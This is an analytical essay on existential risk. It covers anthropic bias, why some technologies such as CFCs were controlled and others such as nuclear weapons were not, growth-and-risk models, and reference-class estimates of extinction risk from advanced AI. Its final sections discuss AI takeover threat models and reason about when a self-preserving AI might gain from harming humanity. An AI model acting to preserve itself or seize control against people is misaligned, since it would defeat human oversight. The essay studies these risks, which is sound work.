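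Thorstad's result shows that anyone who thinks reducing a very high risk is overwhelmingly valuable needs a reason to expect that risk to become very low later. Ord thinks it could, because he expects people either to bring the danger under control within a few centuries or to suffer a catastrophe. Thorstad's result doesn't show that the risk is low today.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has written about the long decline in violence, argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fear of catastrophe is itself dangerous. He cites the American arms build-up in response to a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop a nuclear programme that had already ended. He also thinks killing enormous numbers of people is much harder than alarming scenarios suggest, because an attacker needs skill, secrecy and reliable collaborators.

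Pinker is right that false alarms can do harm, but his evidence of declining violence mostly concerns ordinary deaths, which can fall while the risk of a rare catastrophe rises. In 2017 he bet the astronomer Martin Rees that no act of bioterrorism or biological accident starting by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties within six months. Whether he won depends on the origin of COVID-19, which is still disputed.

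### Whether survival is evidence of safety

The historical record cannot include human extinction, because no one would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer than it was. If asteroid impacts often wiped out potential observers, the observers who evolved would tend to find few recent impacts, even if impacts were common.

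An example with invented numbers shows the effect. The chance of a huge impact over some long period is 50 per cent on one theory and 10 per cent on a safer one. On both, an impact has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. People at the end of the period look back and find no impact.

| | Dangerous theory | Safer theory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no impact | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Chance of no impact, given that people survived | 91% | 99% | 1.1 |
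| Chance that people survived | 55% | 91% | 1.65 |

The lack of catastrophes in the record seems to favour the lower-risk theory by 1.8 to 1. But if only survivors can observe the record, Ćirković and his colleagues would use the second row, where the record hardly favours either theory.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias, because people should also count their own survival as evidence. Survival favours the safer theory by 1.65 to 1, and multiplying this by the ratio in the second row restores the original 1.8. The dispute is about whether people can learn from a fact that they could not have observed to be false. Thomas seems right that they can. Someone who survives a firing squad could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss.

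Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much their limit on natural risk would change if the bias were real. They assumed that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If that stage arrives by a single chance event, the limit changes by less than a factor of two, however rare the event is. This is because when extinction is likely, the few populations that become observers must do so early, so they find a short history behind them, whereas humans find a long one.

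The bias is severe only if observers almost never appear early. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues consider this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

The anthropic shadow matters even less for nuclear war, since most such wars would leave survivors who knew about them. The 81 years without one are ordinary evidence about the risk, weak mainly because the period is short.

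### Wealth and interdependence

Whether a disaster becomes a catastrophe also depends on how well people cope with it. People in 1900 were much poorer and knew far less about disease, but more of them grew their own food. Only about one in seven lived in a city, compared with more than half today.

Rees has warned that a catastrophe that cut off power and food supplies would soon make cities uninhabitable. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who doubt that species loss alone threatens humanity and worry more about how several stresses might combine. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, objects on related grounds to the natural limit on extinction, because the early humans who survived volcanoes and asteroids did not depend on a civilization that those events could destroy. Even a small asteroid could now start a war if a government mistook the explosion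 for a nuclear attack.

On the other hand, humans now live in far more places than for most of their history, and they understand germs, nutrition and weather. Rich societies can also pay for reserves and repairs. The fall in deaths from disasters is strong evidence that the protection from wealth has outweighed the added risk from interdependence when shocks hit one region at a time, because the rest of the world can send food, fuel and doctors. The loss of fertilizer exports in 2026 affected more regions at once, and other exporters replaced part of the lost supply.

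If a shock hit every region at once, none would have a surplus to send to the others. Trade would then be useful mainly for moving what was left to where it was needed, and governments might block even that. No global shock of that size has occurred since the world became so interconnected, so the historical record can't show whether wealth or dependence would matter more. The answer could also depend on how severe a catastrophe is being considered. Dependence on fertilizer and electricity could turn a disaster that would once have killed a few per cent of humanity into one that kills half. But extinction would still require the deaths of people on remote islands and subsistence farms, who depend on those systems least.

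## Why some technologies turned out safer than others

CFCs and nuclear weapons both endangered the whole world. Countries have almost stopped making CFCs, but nine still have nuclear weapons. Better decisions explain some of the difference, but CFCs were also much easier to give up. Luck also mattered, because people developed both technologies before they knew how hard either would be to control.

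### Six technologies compared

The table shows how many years passed from the first large-scale use of each technology until experts recognized its danger, and then until people had most of that danger under control.

| | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | Coal and oil | Air travel | Computerized missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard added | Loss of the ozone layer | Gas attacks | Nuclear war and famine | Extreme warming, larger wars | Faster pandemics | War by false alarm |
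| Hazard removed | Poisonous refrigerants | Almost none | Probably some great-power wars | Famine after local droughts | Possibly some severe influenza | Surprise attack |
| Years to recognized danger | 44 (1974) | 0 (1915) | Recognized before first use | About 200 (1979) | 14 (1933) | Under 1 (1960) |
| Years to effective control | 66 (1996) | 82 (1997) | Not yet, after 81 | Not yet, after about 250 | Not yet, after more than 100 | About 20, and only partial |
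| Who had to agree | A few companies, then every country | The major powers, then 193 countries | Nine countries, mainly two | Nearly every country | Every country with an airport | Each government by itself |
| Cost of the fix | About $5 billion in aid, plus industry's costs | Tens of billions of dollars to destroy stocks | Loss of the strongest deterrent | Trillions of dollars | Closed borders | Low |
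| Part played by luck | Large: chlorine was cheaper than bromine | Moderate: gas thins out | Large: bombs are hard to make | Moderate: solar power became cheap | Large: SARS patients were visibly ill | Moderate: known false alarms came outside the worst crises |

Several of these entries are judgements. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but the table uses 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that waiting for visible warming might mean acting too late. In 1933 governments agreed on health rules for aircraft, mainly to stop yellow fever. In 1960 the rising Moon caused a new American radar in Greenland to signal a Soviet missile attack.

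How much countries would lose by giving up a technology explains more about whether it was controlled than how early people recognized the danger or how many countries had to agree. Physicists understood the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had built one, and only nine countries would have to give them up, but all nine have kept them. CFCs were in use for 44 years before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer, yet every country has ratified the treaty to phase them out.

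### Ozone and climate

CFCs and carbon dioxide last a long time and spread throughout the atmosphere, so each country's emissions harm every other country. But CFCs had a few uses, and companies could sell substitutes for nearly all of them. Coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and replacing them means rebuilding power stations, vehicles, heating and much of heavy industry.

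Governments also had stronger selfish reasons to act on ozone than on carbon dioxide. According to American estimates in the 1980s, the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because the cuts were cheap and would prevent so many skin cancers. The calculation for carbon dioxide is usually less favourable. If a country suffers 5 per cent of the world's climate damage, it pays the whole cost of closing a coal plant but receives a twentieth of the climate benefit.

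The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and supplies. No climate treaty has an equivalent rule, though the European Union's charge on the carbon in some imports, which applies from 2026, has a similar purpose.

Climate change now resembles the ozone problem more than it did in 2010. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, so many countries now build them simply to save money. Steel, cement and long-distance flights still lack a cheap substitute for fossil fuels.

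### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Armies gave up poison gas partly because it gained them little against soldiers with masks. Nuclear weapons are harder to give up because leaders believe they prevent invasion, and no defense protects cities from nuclear attack the way masks protected soldiers from gas.

This difference also means that a nuclear ban would need almost perfect verification, while a chemical weapons ban can still be worthwhile if inspectors miss some weapons. Suppose every country had agreed to disarm and one secretly kept 100 tonnes of gas. At the First World War's rate of about 1.4 tonnes per death, that gas would kill about 70 people. Nerve agents are far deadlier, but even they would give that country little power over a large one, whereas ten hidden nuclear warheads could destroy ten cities.

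Nuclear weapons are easier to control than chemical weapons in one respect, because making the material for them takes a large, expensive plant and making chemical weapons doesn't. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing at least 13 people. A weapon as easy to make as sarin and as destructive as a nuclear bomb would be far more dangerous than either.

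### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care or wisdom.

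In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In a thought experiment called "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it too. In the optimistic version, governments might then have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, enforcing the ban with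 constant searches and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions would have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons until society was too broken to make any more.

From this he develops the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless people change how they govern the world. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. To avoid this, the world would have to leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing harm or solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks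 it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The historical record doesn't give much reason for confidence either. Suppose people have drawn a thousand balls and none was black. If 0.3 per cent of the balls were black, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of that result, and the next thousand draws would have a 95 per cent chance of including a black ball. The result would be more likely if the percentage were much lower, but it doesn't rule out 0.3 per cent.

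Bostrom is right that nobody in 1933 could have known how hard a bomb would be to make, but he understates how much wisdom helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons afterward. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today only nine do. Treaties, inspections and alliances are part of the reason, as Bostrom acknowledges, though they could work only because the material for a bomb was so hard to make.

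### The argument that societies adapt

One objection to the urn model is that an invention's colour, meaning how dangerous it is, can change after people draw it. Flying was very dangerous until engineers learned from crashes. Poison gas killed a smaller share of its victims once soldiers had good masks. CFCs might have become a black ball, or something close to one, if governments had ignored them, but countries nearly eliminated their use.

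The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar view in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), he thought people could not develop the useful technologies without the harmful ones, because both depend on the same science. He also doubted that modern societies would accept a ban on invention, and concluded that people could only adapt as they went along.

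Bostrom allows for adaptation, since he says a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. The disagreement is about whether protection will arrive in time. Protection took decades for CFCs and for gas, and it came partly because people could survive the early failures and learn from them. When two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, 56 people died, and engineers learned from the crashes how to build safer aircraft. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, people would have lost several cities before they could learn much. An engineered disease could spread around the world before anyone learned how to stop it.

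### Why faster progress could reduce risk

If a dangerous period ends only when better protection arrives, getting through it quickly could be safer than slowing down. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study this possibility with a series of models. In the simplest, the yearly hazard rate of existential catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology. The probability of surviving to year t is

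S = e^(−cumulative hazard),

where the cumulative hazard is the sum of the hazard rates over all the years until then. Each level of technology adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. Doubling the speed of progress halves that time, and so halves the cumulative hazard.

Suppose the world faces a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year until it develops technology that makes it safe, which takes 200 years. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent. If technology develops twice as fast, the hazard lasts 100 years and the chance falls to 9.5 per cent. If progress stops, the hazard never ends, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 years and keeps rising.

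This holds even if the next technologies are more dangerous than today's. Faster progress then raises the risk sooner, so people living through it might think it was a mistake, but it also gets the world past the most dangerous years sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the world was probably safer in 1924 than today, but going back to 1924 would mean living through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

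The argument requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero eventually, and quickly enough. If it never does, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. The simplest model gives no reason to expect such a fall. The argument also concerns only existential catastrophe. Humanity can recover from a war or famine that kills 1 per cent of people, so it can live with some risk of one indefinitely.

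### Risks that come only once

The hazard in this example is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A transition risk comes from introducing a new technology, like the risk of the first test of an unfamiliar weapon. If introducing each of ten technologies carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. Introducing them faster doesn't change this risk, but not introducing them would avoid it.

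Moving faster could make each step more dangerous, because people have less time to learn from one step before taking the next. The table is based on the assumption that doubling the speed doubles the risk of each step.

| Risk | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, for 200 years at normal speed | 18% | 9.5% |
| Ten one-off risks of 1% each | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Ten one-off risks that rise to 2% each when rushed | 9.6% | 18% |
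| The yearly risk and the rushed one-off risks together | 26% | 26% |

In the last row, shortening the dangerous period lowers the risk by as much as haste raises it. The safest speed is in between, at about 1.4 times normal, where the total risk is about 25 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the December revision of their paper that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite if rushing makes experiments more dangerous, but remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

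The safest speed of progress can be above zero and still be slower than today's. If each one-off risk in the example were 4 per cent at normal speed instead of 1 per cent, the safest speed would be about 0.7 times normal. The result is an argument against stopping progress for good, but it doesn't show whether the world should speed up or slow down. That depends on the size of the two kinds of risk, which nobody has measured.

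### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also offer a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them, while their lives and futures are worth more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

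In this version of the model, a society with technology level A consumes a share x of what it could produce and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard rate to a quarter if A stays the same. A society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety therefore keeps its old level of consumption and halves its hazard rate.

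Whether it would choose to spend enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. If γ is 1.5, the figure used in the example, it is worth about a third as much. Long-term survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise people always spend too little on safety to bring the hazard down fast enough.

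Macroeconomists often estimate that γ is above 1, which supports the model. But those estimates are based on how people save and take ordinary risks today. They may not apply to a society many times richer that is deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

In the example, year 0 represents 1949 and the hazard reaches 0.1 per cent a year by about now. It peaks at a little under 0.2 per cent around 2050. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points. After the peak, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

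Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose today's hazard to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and they chose other values partly to make the curve easy to see. None of these numbers is therefore evidence about the actual risk.

There is better evidence that richer societies spend more on safety in general. Clancy cites studies showing that health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this money prevents ordinary deaths, and people who pay for their own medical care get the benefit themselves. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort because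 it leaves out the cost of regulation and the spending that also reduces smaller risks.

Smallpox eradication was cheap, and it depended more on a good vaccine and international cooperation than on the wealth of the people it protected. *Securing posterity*, a popular account of the argument in Works in Progress, gives it as an example of wealth and innovation defeating an old threat, though.

### When protection doesn't keep up

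Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument. In it, some technologies advance faster while the policies and tools that keep people safe improve at the same pace as before, which can make catastrophe certain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 10 per cent per century today, and that better institutions will cut the danger of any given technology to a sixteenth of its present level over the next three centuries. The hazard then falls to an eighth of today's level if technology becomes twice as powerful in that time, but only to half if it becomes eight times as powerful. If both trends continue in the same way, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 18 per cent with the slower growth in power. With the faster growth, the chance reaches 84 per cent within 10,000 years and keeps rising towards certainty.

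The hazard declines on both paths, so people on the faster one might believe they were becoming safe. They would be wrong to let technology grow almost as fast as their protection against it.

Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In that version, risk came from consumption. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), Thorstad finds this plausible for climate change but not for engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as biology advances, however much people consume. He also doubts that spending more on safety would always help. For example, technology that can deflect an asteroid could also steer one towards Earth. He adds that real governments may not choose the best policy.

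Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model is robust to this criticism. That seems fair about the source of risk, because the hazard now depends directly on technology. But the model still assumes that spending on safety works, and the benefit from policy depends on governments choosing well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress could increase the risk if policy is far from optimal.

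Even rich and sensible governments are likely to spend too little on global safety, because a country with 4 per cent of the world's people receives only about 4 per cent of the benefit when it makes everyone safer. According to a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), modern economies may be systematically better at creating dangerous capabilities than at building safeguards against them. If so, the counterexample may describe the world better than the main model.

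One response, which economists and philosophers call differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional and study only its speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes germs easier to engineer may reduce risk more than any change in the overall speed of technological development. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study growth and existential risk in the case of AI.

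### Clancy's estimate for science

Clancy, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is worth having if it brings engineered pandemics sooner. He estimated that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, because science makes people richer and healthier for a long time. He compared those benefits with forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

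In his model, if civilization itself isn't at risk, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as new dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of the world's people each year. At today's population, that is more than 12 million deaths. The experts' forecasts imply that each year between 2030 and 2050 has roughly a 0.35 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity. Even if each such pandemic killed 10 per cent of humanity, the average toll would be about 0.035 per cent a year, less than a quarter of the break-even level.

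Including extinction can change the result. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In one version of his model, if the experts are right, it would be better not to speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. If the superforecasters are right, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the risk to outweigh the benefits. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament gave little evidence about which group is right.

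The same forecasts give some support to the idea of racing to safety. The experts' medians imply an annual chance of a large engineered pandemic of about 0.05 per cent from 2050 to 2100, a seventh of the rate for the previous two decades. The superforecasters' figures barely fall, from about 0.06 to 0.05 per cent. These comparisons are rough, because the medians for different dates may come from different people. A later fall in risk would also favour faster science only if science itself caused the fall.

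Clancy describes how funding university science could bring bioweapons forward without doing the same for AI that might defend against them. The funding would speed up academic biology, but much AI research takes place in companies, which it would not reach. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample likewise speeds up a danger without speeding up the protection against it.

### How well the models fit the cases

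Ozone fits the Kuznets curve well. Economic growth increased CFC production for decades, then wealthy countries paid for substitutes and helped poorer ones switch. The United States banned most CFC spray cans before it had clear evidence of damage. But ozone is an easy test for the model, because countries didn't need to be very rich to afford the fix.

The history of CFCs also shows why it matters which technologies speed up. If the chemical industry had been 20 years ahead and atmospheric science had not, CFC production would have reached its 1974 level in 1954, before Lovelock invented his detector and before the British began measuring ozone at Halley Bay. If both fields had advanced faster together, people would probably have found the problem after releasing fewer CFCs.

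Climate change partly fits this pattern. Emissions have fallen in many rich countries, and growth paid for much of the research that made solar power cheap. If every technology had advanced twice as fast, the world might have spent half as long burning coal before cheaper energy arrived. But in the simplest model, the danger ends once people leave a dangerous stage behind, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air after people stop using the technology that produced it. Rich countries also still emit far more than they would if they took full account of the harm to everyone else.

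The number of nuclear warheads rose until 1986 and then fell by more than four-fifths, which resembles the curve, but wealth doesn't explain the fall. The fall came with the end of the Cold War, and Russia dismantled thousands of weapons during the 1990s while its economy was collapsing. Since then the nuclear powers have become much richer, and the number of warheads available for use has been rising again.

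One likely reason, given in a comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that governments may pay for dangerous weapons because they fear that a rival will conquer them, and that fear doesn't go away as they get richer. Wealth may even help them build more. The danger also depends heavily on politics. It was much greater during the two weeks of the Cuban missile crisis than in the months before or after, although the technology had hardly changed.

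Faster progress would shorten the time spent in danger only if it led to something that made nuclear weapons much less dangerous, and no such technology is in sight. Even a reliable missile defence could add to the danger, because a country that had one could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the defence was ready.

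## How well past technologies predict the effect of advanced AI

In forecasting, a reference class is a set of past cases that resemble a new one, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which some outcome occurred. Advanced AI belongs to many reference classes, including inventions, weapons and newly capable species, and the resulting estimates of its chance of causing human extinction differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

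### Choosing a reference class

The philosopher Alan Hájek's paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) explains why more data wouldn't settle the choice of reference class. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 50-year-old Englishman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 60. Englishmen of his age, smokers and marathon runners all have different death rates, and the narrowest class that fits him may contain nobody else. Hájek argues that every major theory of probability faces some version of this problem, and that a probability only makes sense relative to some condition. The chance of catastrophe given that AI is a general-purpose technology may therefore differ from the chance given that AI is more capable than people.

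Research on forecasting offers a reason to use base rates anyway. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo describe a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40 per cent of the similar teams he had known had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Their own project took another eight years. People planning a project imagine how it will go and overlook most of the ways it could be delayed, whereas a base rate includes those delays.

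The curriculum team had close matches to compare itself with. In a 2010 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that base rates work much less well for something whose causal structure differs from that of anything before it. He also complained that people use base rates to end an argument too early: they announce a reference class and refuse to discuss the details of the case. Opponents can reply with a reference class of their own, an exchange that forecasters call reference class tennis.

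Zach Freitas-Groff argues in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) that the discussion should start with a base rate. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

### Counting inventions that didn't cause extinction

Freitas-Groff picked out from a list of historic inventions those that might once have seemed capable of causing something like human extinction, and none did. He combined this record with a prior, an assumption about the risk made before seeing any data, because dividing zero extinctions by the number of inventions would put the risk from AI at zero, which is far too confident.

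He used the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary invention to the record and counting it as half an extinction. After n threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2 + 2n).

His estimate is 4.5 per cent if he groups similar inventions into categories, which implies ten categories, and about 0.5 per cent if he counts every invention separately, which implies about 91 inventions. A third method, which estimates the number of past threats from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening, gives 5.9 per cent.

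The table compares his prior with two others. A uniform prior, under which every risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, is equivalent to adding two imaginary inventions to the record, one of them fatal. The sceptical prior, a hypothetical example, is equivalent to adding 100, one of them fatal.

| Prior | Ten categories | 91 single inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Jeffreys | 4.5% | 0.5% |
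| Sceptical | 0.9% | 0.5% |

All six cells use the same history. Counting the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as two inventions instead of one lowers the estimated risk from AI, although nothing about AI has changed. Freitas-Groff thinks his figures are probably too high, because the Jeffreys prior starts from an average risk of 50 per cent and the calculation ignores how long humans have survived.

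The data alone can rule out only very high risks. If each of ten categories of invention had a 37 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity would have a 1 per cent chance of surviving all ten. If the inventions are counted separately, as 91, a 4.9 per cent risk from each gives the same chance of survival.

The calculation also counts only extinctions. If it counted catastrophes that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity, and one of the ten categories had caused one, as industrial warfare arguably did, the Jeffreys estimate would be 1.5 / 11, or about 14 per cent. It also leaves out any risks that an invention removed. A vaccine that ended smallpox and a harmless kitchen appliance would both count as zero extinctions, so the method can't estimate a technology's net effect.

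### Species, defects and asteroids

Freitas-Groff's other reference classes give very different answers. The table shows his estimates for the first 50 years of AI more capable than humans.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinctions after a more capable species appears | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Extinction from a threatening invention | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | Almost 0–58.5% |
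| Deaths from today's AI, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

He gives the most weight to the more capable species, then to the known threats. He considers the AI figure uninformative because his data contained at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed anyone. Combining the classes gives about 4 per cent with an ordinary average and 0.03 per cent with a geometric one, which gives very small estimates much more influence.

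The figure for species also depends on what Freitas-Groff counts. About half the world's large animal species died out after humans reached their habitats. Humans are the only species known to have done this, so he also averages the losses over other intelligent species that caused none. The average is about 6 per cent across the eight species of great ape and 0.1 per cent across 450 primate species. Someone who thinks advanced AI would resemble humans has little reason to include gorillas in the average, but the base rate was supposed to inform that judgement about AI.

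He separately estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control, and gets averages of about 16 to 26 per cent. These figures are based partly on how much governments and companies control today, so they don't measure the chance of a catastrophe. They suggest that AI could gain a great deal of influence without causing extinction.

### Comparing features instead of counting cases

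Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* examines what the causes of past disasters had in common. Germs copy themselves and adapt, and their victims often have no defence against them. Armies coordinate large numbers of people to gain land, resources or power. Steinhardt thinks AI could do all of these things, because people can copy software at will, retrain it quickly and teach many copies to work together. Humans, by contrast, evolved for groups of about 150.

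AI could also help scientists prevent famine and slow climate change, and he counts it in AI's favour that most earlier technologies were harmless. But he gives more weight to the features AI shares with germs and armies. From history, he estimates a 5 per cent chance over 25 years of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, and he adds 10 percentage points for AI.

Comparing features avoids the problem of how many inventions to count, but the result depends on which features people choose. Computer worms also copy themselves and spread to machines without defences, yet the NotPetya worm came nowhere near causing a global catastrophe. Steinhardt's own study of extinct animals suggests that dependence also matters, since an invading species is usually most dangerous when it doesn't depend on the one it threatens. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because they starve when prey become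 rare. Humans could hunt mammoths to extinction because they could live on other food.

Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. By Steinhardt's reasoning, a system trying to survive would have little to gain from human extinction until machines could provide these without people. This dependence gives much less protection against smaller catastrophes, or against people who use AI to cause harm.

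### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think electricity is a better comparison for AI than a new species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control and predict that its economic and social effects will take decades.

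"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products with it and from getting people to adopt them. Electric power barely improved productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. AI faces similar obstacles. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

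If AI spreads this slowly, governments will have time to respond, as they did with CFCs. But slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganize. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much governments spend on making society resilient.

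They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and rivals can match the best systems within months. They conclude that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have serious downsides and would soon fail. This is a good argument for resilience, but it also makes AI look harder to control than nuclear weapons, and closer to the "easy nukes" of Bostrom's thought experiment.

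The journalist Derek Thompson replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in May 2026 (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). According to them, he accepts that AI has affected jobs slowly so far but thinks its risks are abnormal, because it can gain abilities that even its developers don't expect. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That objection seems right, because the way a technology spreads through offices is weak evidence of the most damage it could do.

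A single AI model, whether disappointing or impressive, is weak evidence about whether advanced AI will resemble past technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that some readers came to agree with its view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them.

### A century of invention in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. The amount of research that AI can do has been growing hundreds of times faster than the number of human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect total research effort to grow at a rate closer to that of AI once AI can replace human researchers. Slow experiments and limits on building new equipment would hold progress back, but they think it would probably still accelerate greatly.

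Governments might not act faster if AI accelerates technological progress. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. If technology advanced ten times as fast but diplomacy took just as long, governments would face 130 years' worth of new technology in those 13 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new weapons and new opportunities for dictators, but also better tools for making collective decisions.

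Faster technological progress also makes historical base rates ambiguous. Steinhardt's rate for events that kill 1 per cent of humanity is about 2 per cent a year, which gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one in a decade. If the risk depends on technological change rather than elapsed time, a decade with a century of progress would have a century's risk, or 87 per cent. Steinhardt found no sign that catastrophes had become more frequent as growth accelerated, which counts against the higher figure, although the world has never had growth that fast.

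Compressing technological progress into a shorter period could instead reduce the total risk if protective technologies arrive early enough, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model. The order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive matters more when progress is fast. For example, a vaccine that arrives five years after an engineered germ can't prevent the deaths that the germ has already caused.

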